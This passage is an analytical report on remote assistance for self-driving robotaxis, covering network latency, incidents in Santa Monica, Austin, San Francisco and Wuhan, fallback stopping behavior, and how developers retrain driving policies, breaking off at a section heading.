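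Typical delays are a poor measure of safety because the dangerous delays are the unusual ones. Waymo's figures are medians (Markey's office treats them as averages), so half of all messages take longer. If 99 of every 100 messages took 150 milliseconds and the other took two seconds, the median would be 150 milliseconds and the average only about 169, but a car at 65 mph would travel 58 meters while waiting for the slow one.

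Slow messages also tend to cluster. A mobile network gets congested where many people are using it, such as outside a stadium after a game, and a car is also more likely to meet closed streets and police directing traffic there. Even if only a small share of messages are slow, they could therefore include many of those that matter most. May Mobility's worst-case latency is more than three times its usual latency, but the figure would be more useful if the company also said how often such delays happen and how long they last.

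### Experiments on driving with a delay

A remote driver sees the car where it was a moment ago. If it drifts left, the driver steers right, but the correction arrives after the car has drifted further. The driver sees no improvement and steers harder, and when both corrections take effect, the car swings too far to the right. People can adapt to a steady delay by steering earlier and more gently, but they have more trouble when the delay keeps changing.

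Both documents from Markey's office rely on a 2019 driving-simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues for their claims about a latency of 300 milliseconds. The February letter says that this much latency can reduce driving performance, while the later report makes the stronger claim that it can make remote driving dangerous. A driver who holds the lane less precisely has performed worse, but whether that is dangerous depends on the speed, the width of the lane and what is nearby.

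More recently, *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) points to a similar range, though it tested people steering a small mobile robot, not a car. Of the six levels of delay tested, people drove significantly more slowly at 300 milliseconds than at 200, and strayed further from the intended path. Smaller delays produced no statistically significant change from one level to the next, so the study places the critical threshold between 200 and 300 milliseconds. But its statistics imply only about ten participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect at 100 or 200 milliseconds. The participants could also slow down to compensate, which a remote driver on a freeway can't always do safely.

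*A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used a gaming steering wheel to drive a test vehicle over a real wireless network. Messages took about 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the operator and 100 the other way, close to the figures Motional gave for its cars. The difference is probably because video contains much more data than steering commands. The experiment also added artificial delays of 300 to 500 milliseconds to the command path, and the test vehicle was not meant to reproduce the dynamics of a full-size car.

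Researchers have proposed different limits on delay in remote driving. Provost and colleagues cite one study in which performance began to worsen at 100 milliseconds and became unacceptable after 500, and another that recommends a maximum of 170. A common design target is 100 to 150 milliseconds. Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers measure different parts of the loop. A limit of 300 milliseconds for video alone is much looser than the same limit for video and commands together. The 500-millisecond loop in Luxembourg would exceed nearly all of these limits, before adding the remote driver's reaction time.

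### Why there is no limit for remote advice

None of these experiments tested remote assistance. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified how much delay makes remote advice dangerous, but it has announced a bill that would set standards.

A limit on the delay of remote advice would be hard to derive from studies of remote steering. When a person steers remotely, delay affects every small correction, so researchers can measure how far the car strays from its lane. Late advice, by contrast, does harm only if the scene has changed since the person looked at it and the car follows the advice anyway. If a car is waiting behind a parked truck, advice that arrives three seconds late may still be good. But if a cyclist has pulled alongside in that time, the advice may be unsafe, and safety depends on whether the car notices the cyclist.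 Developers say that their cars reject unsafe advice, but a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

Transmission accounts for a small part of the delay. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time an agent needs to look at the scene. If that means five seconds, two 250-millisecond transmissions account for a tenth of it. Moving the work from the Philippines to the United States would save 0.2 seconds, or 4%. Waymo also says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies.

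A more useful standard might limit how old the information behind a piece of advice can be when the car acts on it. To set that limit, researchers would have to find out how often a scene changes enough in three, five or ten seconds to make the advice wrong, and how often the car fails to detect the change.

### Gaps and congestion in the network

A remote supervisor also needs a connection that doesn't drop. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, tested this in Modena, Italy, where the city has installed roadside radio units linked by optical fiber. They drove a car around a route at an average of 30 km/h, about 19 mph, and sent the same video over 5G and over the roadside radio at once. The radio was faster for 96.7% of the packets (small blocks of data) that they compared. (The formula printed in the paper has the subtraction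 the wrong way round for this result, presumably by mistake.)

Video sent over the radio dropped out whenever the car left the roadside units' coverage, and 5G then filled in. The 5G connection was more consistent along the route, but Cauchi and colleagues report intermittent gaps in both connections. When they compared the amount of video sent and received, they counted any packet that took over 100 milliseconds to arrive as missing, which is sensible because an old image is of little use to someone trying to avoid a crash.

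The tests support the claim that two networks deliver video more reliably than one, but not the researchers' broader conclusion that combining the two makes remote driving practical. Nobody steered the car remotely during the drives, and the researchers measured the delay from camera to screen in a laboratory. They also say that 5G channels in Italy are uncrowded because few people there use 5G yet. A robotaxi in a busy American city would share the network with many more phones and would usually have no roadside radio.

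Upload capacity also limits remote supervision. A supervisor needs the car to send video constantly, ideally from several cameras, but mobile networks generally give more capacity to downloads than to uploads. When capacity runs short, the car can reduce the video quality or let the video fall behind. Nuro says its system adapts to network conditions to keep the delay down. But heavier compression removes detail, and a child 50 meters away may already occupy only a few dozen pixels. Several robotaxis stuck at the same closed road would make the shortage worse, because they would all be sending video through the same part of the network.

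A car at 65 mph travels 87 meters during a three-second gap in the connection. If it needed a remote person to drive safely, it would be unsafe for that whole distance. Developers therefore have to build cars that can drive or stop safely without a connection, and several told Markey that theirs can. Some cars pull over when the connection fails, which Markey's office takes as evidence that they depend on remote people. A car that stops safely by itself does not need remote people to avoid a collision, though it may well need them to finish a difficult trip.

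### The collision in Santa Monica

A remote person would have had little time to react before the Santa Monica collision. The NTSB gives no timings, but every action it reports by the remote agent came after the impact. That is to be expected, because Waymo's agents respond to requests from the car and don't watch it continuously.

In Waymo's model, an attentive driver in the car would have slowed only from 17 to 14 mph before hitting the girl. With hard braking, this would have happened over the last 1.2 meters, which a car at 17 mph covers in about 0.15 seconds. If a driver with the same reflexes had been in an office, any added delay longer than that would have left no time to brake before the impact.

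Waymo's median latency from its US centers is 0.15 seconds in each direction, so it takes 0.3 seconds for the pictures to reach the remote driver and the command to return. If the driver in Waymo's model brakes only half as hard, the margin grows to about 0.3 seconds, and the delay uses all of it. Either way, the remote driver would have hit the girl at about 17 mph, while the car's own system had slowed to under 6 mph. This calculation uses Waymo's model of a human driver, which may be too pessimistic. A driver who reacted half a second sooner than the model assumes could have helped somewhat from an office, but would have helped much more in the car.

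Collision alerts also arrive too late. Waymo designs them to reach an operator in about 100 milliseconds, but a car braking hard from 6 mph stops in a third of a second, before anybody could read the alert and respond.

NHTSA asked Waymo when the car had requested remote help, where the agent was and how long any transmission delay lasted. The public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers. Those answers could show much about how Waymo handled the aftermath, but they probably wouldn't change the conclusion about the impact.

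### One person for dozens of cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars.

Only some of these cars are moving at any given time. Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week in February, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If they averaged 15 mph, about 1,600 were moving at a typical moment, or 23 for each agent. To give each moving car its own watcher, Waymo would have needed about 1,600 people on duty around the clock, or a staff of around 6,700 working 40-hour weeks.

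A remote supervisor would spend nearly every shift watching a car drive properly, then have to react within a second when it didn't. People are bad at staying that alert even when they are sitting in the car, and watching through a video feed would make it harder.

The best argument for a remote watcher is that good drivers anticipate hazards as well as react to them. NHTSA says other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were near the school that morning. Somebody watching the video might have noticed them five seconds before the collision, when a car going 17 mph would still have been 38 meters away, and told the car to slow down. That advice could still have helped after a delay of 1.5 seconds. But Waymo would have needed a person watching that car at that moment. It could make every car just as cautious by training its driving policy to slow down near schools during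 drop-off.

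## What remote helpers do and what happens when they fail

Remote helpers respond to requests from cars whose software can't interpret a scene with enough confidence. They also deal with police, collisions and breakdowns. They usually have at least a few seconds to respond, because a car that needs help normally slows down or stops. But a helper can give a wrong answer, as one did after a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin in January 2026. And if too many cars request help at once, as they did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the answers may come too late to keep traffic moving.

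### From question to answer

*Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) explains remote assistance with a scene like this one. Traffic cones narrow a road from two lanes to one, but some have fallen over. The car's software detects the cones but can't work out which lane they close.

The car sends a request, and Waymo's system assigns it to a free agent who is certified for that kind of question. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent can watch live video from the exterior cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the car has detected. If a cone appears in the video but not in the 3D picture, the agent knows the car has missed it.

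The car sends the agent a short question, such as which lane the cones close. The agent can answer it, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated cases, draw a suggested path. The driving policy probably treats an answer about the cones as one more fact to use in planning its own path, and a drawn path as a proposal that the car can compare with its latest sensor data. In a video that Waymo cites, an agent suggests a path and the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to cross it.

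The car keeps processing its surroundings while it waits for a remote helper's answer. A van blocking its lane may drive off, or a better view of traffic cones may show the car how to get past them. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its cars sometimes ask for more context even when they could proceed confidently. Some questions have little to do with driving, such as whether a passenger is still aboard or the cabin is clean.

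Other companies divide the work differently. When a May Mobility car proposes a maneuver outside its pre-approved behavior, an agent approves it or suggests another. Motional's cars stop and send the agent a description of the situation and a plan. If cars are queued at a hotel entrance, for example, the agent might suggest two lane changes to get around them. Approving a plan is quicker than making one, but a hurried agent may approve a bad plan.

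Miller argues that a car is well designed if it detects when it can't interpret a situation and requests help, since the alternatives are to freeze or to guess. He compares it to a taxi driver radioing a dispatcher. This is a good answer to people who regard any human help as proof that the cars don't drive themselves. But a taxi driver who can't reach the dispatcher can park and think, or ask someone in the street. The case for remote assistance therefore depends a good deal on what the car does when no helper responds.

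### Moving a stopped car from a distance

Remote advice doesn't help when a car won't move. In early 2026, a police officer at a shooting scene in Austin had to climb into a Waymo car and drive it to a parking garage. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that he took about 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute, while talking to Waymo, to switch off the automated driving system and drive away. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes. That is quick for a breakdown, but it is a long time to occupy an officer at a shooting.

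Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely in such situations, at up to 10 mph. According to the company's letter to Markey, they may do so only after advice, a system reboot and short "nudges" forward or backward have failed. The car must be going 2 mph or less when they take over, and it checks the connection quality and its own condition before it accepts commands. Tesla says this lets staff move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for a first responder or an employee to reach it.

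Waymo has built a much narrower tool for cars that have stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the car to roll forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

| | Tesla's remote driving | Waymo's 2 mph tool |
|---|---|---|
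| When staff may use it | After all other help has failed | When a car has stopped beside a fast road's shoulder |
| What the person controls | The car's movement, directly | A short roll forward at a fixed steering angle |
| Top speed | 10 mph | 2 mph |
| Travel during a 1.5-second delay | 6.7 m | 1.3 m |

With Tesla's method, an operator could steer around a fire hose or back out of a junction, which Waymo's tool doesn't allow, but could also hit someone. At 10 mph a car travels more than its own length during a 1.5-second delay, so a cautious operator would drive much slower than the limit in a crowd. Tesla didn't say in its letter whether the car's own collision avoidance stays on while the operator is driving, which would matter more than the exact speed limit.

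Neither method replaces staff who can go to the car. Someone has to fetch a car with a flat battery or a damaged wheel, and a city with several hundred robotaxis may need many people to do this on a day when many cars are stranded.

### How often the cars need help

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for its 3,000 cars, about half of them in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The Event Response Team, a senior group that handles collisions and deals with the police, works only in the United States. Each agent takes the next suitable request, answers it and becomes available for another.

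All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars get help, according to his office. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. It also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. May Mobility said that companies count such events differently, so comparing them could mislead people. Nuro cited security and confidentiality, and Aurora said only that the frequency varies. Motional gave no frequency but said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. That suggests its cars have become better at getting around obstacles such as parked trucks, but it doesn't show whether they ask for help less often overall.

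The companies' objection to raw counts is reasonable, because a developer could halve its requests by programming its cars to guess more often, and a public ranking by number of requests would reward it for doing so. But without a count, Waymo's statement that the "vast majority" of requests resolve themselves could describe very different workloads for its agents. Suppose 90% do. At the February mileage, agents would still answer 40,000 requests a week if the cars made one every 10 miles, but only 400 if they made one every 1,000 miles.

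Waymo's staffing sets a loose upper limit on how often remote agents answer requests from its cars. If each agent can handle two requests a minute, 70 agents could answer 140 a minute, while the fleet drives about 400 miles in that time. Agents therefore can't be answering more than about one request every three miles. The true rate must be well below that, since agents have other duties and spend some time waiting for work, but it could be one every 10 miles or one every 500.

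More useful figures would include how often an agent's answer changed what the car did, how often the answer was wrong, and how long the slowest 1% of requests took. Waymo must have most of this information, because it says it logs every interaction, measures agents on correctness and speed, and immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended. Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

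The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed the bus, going east, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

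The car had made the right decision before it asked for help. If it had sent no request or received no reply, it might well have stayed stopped until the bus folded its stop arms.

The NTSB hasn't explained why the agent answered "No", and its investigation continues. The three westbound vehicles passed between the Waymo car and the bus, so they may have briefly hidden the lights or the stop arms from the car's cameras. Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection had made the video out of date. Lack of a license seems unlikely to be the problem, because the agent was in Michigan and the office's concern about licenses is with Waymo's staff in the Philippines. A slow connection could have contributed, but a bus normally keeps its stop arms out for much longer than the fraction of a second a message takes.

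The event also tests the companies' assurance that their cars ignore unsafe advice. Zoox made the broadest claim, writing that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk. Waymo wrote that its system "can" reject suggestions and that it refuses unsafe paths. The Michigan agent gave a wrong answer to a factual question rather than suggesting a path. The lane ahead of the car was presumably clear, so a collision check would not have flagged the answer.

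A car has more trouble rejecting a wrong fact, because it asked for the fact in the first place. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time in either direction. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the agent says "No":

$$\frac{P(\text{active}\mid\text{No})}{P(\text{inactive}\mid\text{No})} = \frac{P(\text{active})}{P(\text{inactive})}\times\frac{P(\text{No}\mid\text{active})}{P(\text{No}\mid\text{inactive})} = \frac{0.90}{0.10}\times\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.09$$

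Odds of 0.09 correspond to a probability of about 8%, so one wrong answer from a reliable helper has moved the software's estimated probability that the signals are active from high to low. For the estimate to stay above 90% after a "No", it would have to start at about 99.9%, and at that level the software would have little need to ask. Waymo hasn't published how its cars weigh an agent's answers, so this example shows only how a sensible system could go wrong.

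But 8% is still far too high for passing a school bus with children nearby. Waiting would delay the car by perhaps a minute, while driving on could kill someone. The software could therefore require much stronger evidence before moving than before staying put, for example by asking a second agent. If the two agents made mistakes independently, another "No" would lower the chance of active signals to about 0.1%. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because both would be watching the same video and whatever misled one could mislead the other.

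Waymo retrains and recertifies its agents every six months, and in 2025 it had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance program. The auditors reviewed training and practices, spent several days at a remote assistance center, and confirmed that the agents advise the cars without driving them. Waymo doesn't say in its letter whether the auditors also measured how often the agents give wrong answers. Waymo also says it checks in every release cycle that its cars refuse unsafe paths. A test for the Austin problem would have to give the car false answers to factual questions and record how often the car acts on them.

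### The power cut in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed.

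Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, agents took longer to answer, and cars sat at dark intersections waiting for replies. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces a text that Mayor Daniel Lurie sent Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, at 5:46 p.m., saying that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

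Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the state's definition of a stop where a car can't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest staff or first responders had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some cars were stuck in ordinary congestion or behind another vehicle rather than at a dark traffic light.

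In its summary of a later city hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mentions at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

The backlog was a queue, like the one at a supermarket with too few checkouts open. Suppose 200 cars are driving in the blackout and each needs an answer after every eight minutes of driving. Together they send 25 requests a minute. If 10 agents are free to answer, and each can handle two a minute, they can answer only 20:

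$$10 \text{ agents} \times 2 \text{ answers per minute} = 20 < 25$$

At first the backlog grows by five requests a minute. The growth then slows, because a car that is waiting doesn't send new requests. If $N$ is the number of cars, $C$ the number of answers per minute and $T$ the driving time between requests, the average wait $W$ settles at

$$W = \frac{N}{C} - T = \frac{200}{20} - 8 = 2 \text{ minutes}$$

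At any moment, 40 of the 200 cars are standing still. Adding 50 cars more than doubles the wait, to 4.5 minutes, and leaves 90 cars standing still. But if each car needs help only half as often, the agents can keep up and the queue nearly disappears. This sensitivity to demand may help explain why the cars managed for most of the afternoon and then quickly got into trouble.

The figures are hypothetical, but something like them seems more likely than a shortage across all 70 agents. Even if every one of the 7,000 crossings had produced a request, and all of them had come between noon and 6 p.m., the cars would have sent only about 19 a minute. Seventy agents who each took 30 seconds per request could have answered 140 a minute. Perhaps the requests came in bursts, each took much longer than 30 seconds, or only a few agents had the right certification. Stuck cars may also have sent many other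 requests. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of agents available that evening or the cars' average wait.

Such a queue can get worse when a car waiting in an intersection blocks other robotaxis behind it, which may then ask for help too. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, saw some robotaxis blocking others in pictures from that evening. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* points out that helpers may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. He also says the industry is often poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are more than its staff can handle.

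San Francisco's emergency dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo on the phone. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, an official told KTVU (*Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*), and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). SFCTA says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. In its own filing, San Francisco lists three events that directly affected the Fire Department, but says its records can't give a complete picture. Waymo's 96% figure doesn't measure this kind of harm, because a stop counts as ending well even if the car blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes before driving off.

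Most requests may resolve themselves, as Waymo told Markey, but according to Waymo's filing, a car unsure about a dark traffic light waits until an agent answers. During the outage, those cars depended on remote assistance. An average over all requests on all days doesn't show how much help the cars can need during such an event.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Management could have acted sooner, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. But the software also contributed, because it was programmed to ask for help and wait. Waymo's remedies address both problems. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now alerts the company, and staff can mark an area as blacked out so that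 cars there need to ask less often. Zoox describes another safeguard, reducing the number of available robotaxis when its helpers get too busy. In the example above, removing 40 of the 200 cars would end the queue.

Waymo's cars have since blocked San Francisco streets for other reasons. On July 4, 2026, dozens of them got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. In November, cars stopped on flooded streets and Waymo paused its service in the city, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). A fix for dark traffic lights would not have helped in either case. Neither report says whether agents had fallen behind again.

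### What a car does when nobody answers

When a car can't continue its trip, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that makes a crash less likely. It might drive to a parking space, pull onto the shoulder or, if it can do nothing better, stop in its lane. It has to do this without remote help, because the lack of that help may be why it is stopping.

In their letters to Markey, the companies describe similar plans for a lost connection. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars stop in a controlled way or stay where they are if that is safe, and Nuro's move to what the company calls a safe state. Aurora's rule, which Interiano set out, also covers cases where a helper doesn't answer.

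San Francisco showed why the broader rule matters. The network was apparently still working, since cars and agents could exchange messages. A rule that makes a car pull over when it loses its connection would not have applied to a car that was connected but got no answer. A developer could add a time limit after which the car treats an unanswered request as a lost connection. But after waiting two minutes in a jammed intersection, the car might not find a way out. It would be better for the car to pull over before the intersection, or not to enter the blackout area at all.

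Smith argues that the usual definition of a minimal risk condition sets no minimum standard. A developer could claim that its car had reached that condition even if the car stopped in a busy lane where no sensible human driver would. He wants SAE International to set a minimum in its J3016 standard. He also suggests that a car that simply pauses in live traffic to wait for help might belong at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than Level 4. Level 4 implies that a car can deal with its own failures, so Smith is right to ask whether blocking a lane counts as dealing with them.

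How dangerous it is for a self-driving car to stop depends heavily on where it stops. On a quiet side street, it may only cause some honking. On a freeway, a driver approaching at 65 mph needs about 82 meters to react and stop, and might not realize in time that the car ahead isn't moving. A stopped car can also block an ambulance, or leave its passenger to choose between staying in a live lane and walking through traffic. If 40 cars decide to wait at intersections, they can block traffic in a neighborhood, even if the decision is reasonable for each car on its own.

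Moving to a safer place can be dangerous too. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. In a recall notice the following month, Cruise explained that its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Moving out of traffic could have been sensible after a side collision, but the only safe response with a person under the car was to stay still.

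A remote helper could hardly have prevented the dragging. The car reached about 7 mph, and at that speed it would travel 20 feet in two seconds. Regulators took away Cruise's permit after the crash, and the company eventually closed its robotaxi service (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

Waymo says its cars also pull over after they detect a collision, with or without confirmation from a person. This gets the car out of traffic when nobody answers, but it is safe only if the car can detect where everyone is after the impact. A person lying under the bumper may be hidden from most of its sensors. Waymo's letter doesn't explain how its cars rule this out before they move.

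### When a whole fleet stops

On March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, a city in central China. The malfunction began at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who put the number of affected cars at 100 or more. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

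One passenger spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road while trucks drove past on both sides. He told City News Service that his calls from the car's screen kept cutting off and that he eventually got through on another number (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). GDN Online reports that the car doors still opened, but some passengers were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic.

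Police blamed a "system failure" without saying whether it was in the cars, Baidu's servers or the network. Caixin Global reports that the suspected failure triggered safety stops, which suggests that the cars responded as Baidu had programmed them to. If so, it is unclear why that response left them stopped in the middle of a ring road.

In July 2022, WIRED reported that nearly 60 Cruise robotaxis had lost contact with a company server and stopped around San Francisco over a period of about 90 minutes. The cars did all their own driving but still relied on the server to keep going.

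More agents would have shortened the backlog in San Francisco in 2025, but they are little use in this kind of failure, when the system that connects them to the cars is down. Miller says that Apollo Go, unlike Waymo, employs remote operators who can drive its cars. Passengers in Wuhan still waited for hours. The failure may have cut off the operators as well, or there may have been too few of them for 100 cars at once. Ten crews working at the same time, each taking 10 minutes per car including travel, would have cleared 100 cars in 100 minutes.

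Extra remote assistance centers help only with some failures. Waymo has four and can transfer work between them if one loses power. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told the Cyprus Mail that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. But if all four centers use the same faulty software, they could fail at the same time, and a surge in requests affects all of them. Cars would be better protected if they could finish a trip, or at least leave the road, using only their onboard systems.

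China's regulators stopped issuing new licenses for driverless vehicles after the Wuhan stoppage, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. In the United States, Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, which could bring down traffic lights, mobile networks and a company's buildings at once. A developer could provide some of that proof by cutting off remote assistance to several dozen cars on a closed site, then recording where each stops and whether a fire truck can still get through.

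## How the developer trains a new policy

A remote helper can get one car past a row of fallen cones, but the next car will have the same trouble until the developer changes the driving policy. To do that, the developer has to find the event among a huge number of recordings, work out what the car should have done, and train the policy on that scene and many like it. Much of this training takes place in simulation. The retrained policy may handle the scene correctly in the simulator but still fail on the road, and fixing one fault can cause another.

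### Getting the event off the car

Suppose a Waymo car driving at night fails to recognize that a row of cones, two of them knocked over, closes its lane. It enters the lane, brakes hard in front of a barrier, and gets out with advice from a remote agent. The car doesn't crash, but its cameras, lidar and radar have recorded an event worth learning from.

Developers can't keep everything their cars record. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), a talk by the head of Tesla's AI team, says the company's cars each have seven or eight five-megapixel cameras. At 30 frames a second, eight such cameras would produce about 3.6 gigabytes of uncompressed video every second, or 108 gigabytes in half a minute. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* gives the size of a video clip as "several MBs". A five-megabyte clip would be about 20,000 times smaller than that half minute of raw video.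 Ordinary compression explains some of the difference, but the disclosure also warns of limits on resolution and sampling, and says that battery power and connectivity can restrict what a car sends, so a fallen cone 60 meters away might not appear in the data the developer receives.

Waymo runs its own fleet, so its cars could presumably unload recordings by cable when they return to a depot. Waymo says it works with exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) but doesn't say how much each car uploads. Tsui, who runs Waymo's machine-learning platform, says two of its main challenges are finding the most valuable data and learning faster from the latest driving.

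### Finding the event

Waymo's main tool for finding such events is the Critic, a model that reviews driving on the road and in simulation. Waymo says the Critic looks for unsafe or illegal behavior, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. Other software sorts the events into categories, and engineers concentrate on the most complicated ones. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and local communities.

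In the example, hard braking makes the event easy to find. If the closed lane had been empty, the car might have driven smoothly through it, and the Critic would have had to recognize the cones that the driving policy missed.

Tesla collects much of its data from customers' cars, often while a person is driving. Elluswamy says the fleet supplies 500 years of driving, more than Tesla could ever store. He describes several ways to choose what to keep. Engineers can set a rule that triggers a recording, use small neural networks that detect particular situations, or compare what the driving model predicted with what happened.

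Owners have to agree before Tesla can use video from their cars' cameras for training. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* limits these clips to 30 seconds and says Tesla doesn't link them to a particular car. After a collision or an airbag deployment, the car sends a short clip automatically. Tesla can therefore fail to see a near miss if the owner hasn't opted in, even though it may be as instructive as a crash.

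Tesla has also run new software in customers' cars in what it calls shadow mode. In a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, reported by Automotive Testing Technology International in 2018, the company said that features in this mode run in the background without controlling the car, so that it can compare them with its existing software and with human drivers. Electrek reported that during one early Autopilot update, about 1,000 cars received the active version while others ran a version in shadow mode. These accounts are old, but the comparison of predictions with events that Elluswamy describes sounds similar.

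In shadow mode, the new policy runs without controlling the car while a human drives, which is a safe and inexpensive way to find where the two disagree. However, it doesn't show engineers whether the policy could have recovered from its own choices. If the policy would have moved left and the human stays right, the car stays right, and the next comparison starts from the human's position.

Waymo argues that there is no substitute for recordings of cars driving with nobody at the wheel, and says it now has far more of these than recordings of manual driving. The argument partly serves Waymo's own business, but it has some merit, because a human supervisor tends to take over just before the most instructive part of an event. However, driverless recordings also contain the current policy's mistakes, such as entering closed lanes, and a new policy that simply copied the recordings would learn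 to make the same mistakes.

### Learning by imitation

The developer therefore needs an example of better driving. Waymo says it generates "improved, alternative behaviors" from the events that the Critic flags and uses them as training data, but it doesn't explain how it generates them. For the closed lane, the better response might be to slow down earlier and merge left. An example of this could come from a human driver in a similar scene, a larger model, or a search through many simulated paths.

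The simplest way to use such examples is imitation learning, which adjusts the policy's parameters until its planned paths resemble the good ones. It works well for ordinary driving, where there are plenty of examples, but a policy can learn to take the right action in response to the wrong cue. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a study involving Toyota's North American research arm, describes a planner that could detect from the car's current acceleration that the human driver had begun to brake, and learned to slow down in response to that signal instead of the scene ahead. In a driverless car, the signal would be missing because no human starts braking. The researchers corrected this by hiding the acceleration in half of the training examples and distorting it in the rest.

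Small mistakes can also build on one another. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while the scene resembles its training data. A mistake may put the car in a position that no good driver would have been in, where the policy has nothing to imitate. In the worst case, every later step is wrong as well. In a drive of $T$ steps, a first mistake at step $t$ then causes $T-t+1$ bad steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

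$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that this total grows in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$. At ten steps a second, a minute of driving has 600 steps. If the policy makes a mistake once in 10,000 steps, the formula gives as many as 18 bad steps a minute, compared with 0.06 if each mistake affected only its own step. The total is usually lower in real driving because the car can recover. If it always recovers within two seconds, the figure falls to about 1.2. The ability to recover is therefore very valuable, but recordings of good human drivers contain few examples of it.

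Zhu and colleagues found that after imitation learning, their planner began each path about 0.64 meters per second faster than the car was going. The car followed only the first half second or so of each path before replanning, so each new path started from a slightly higher speed. If nothing counteracted the error, seven replans would add 4.5 meters per second, or 10 mph, in under four seconds.

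### Practice in a simulator that reacts

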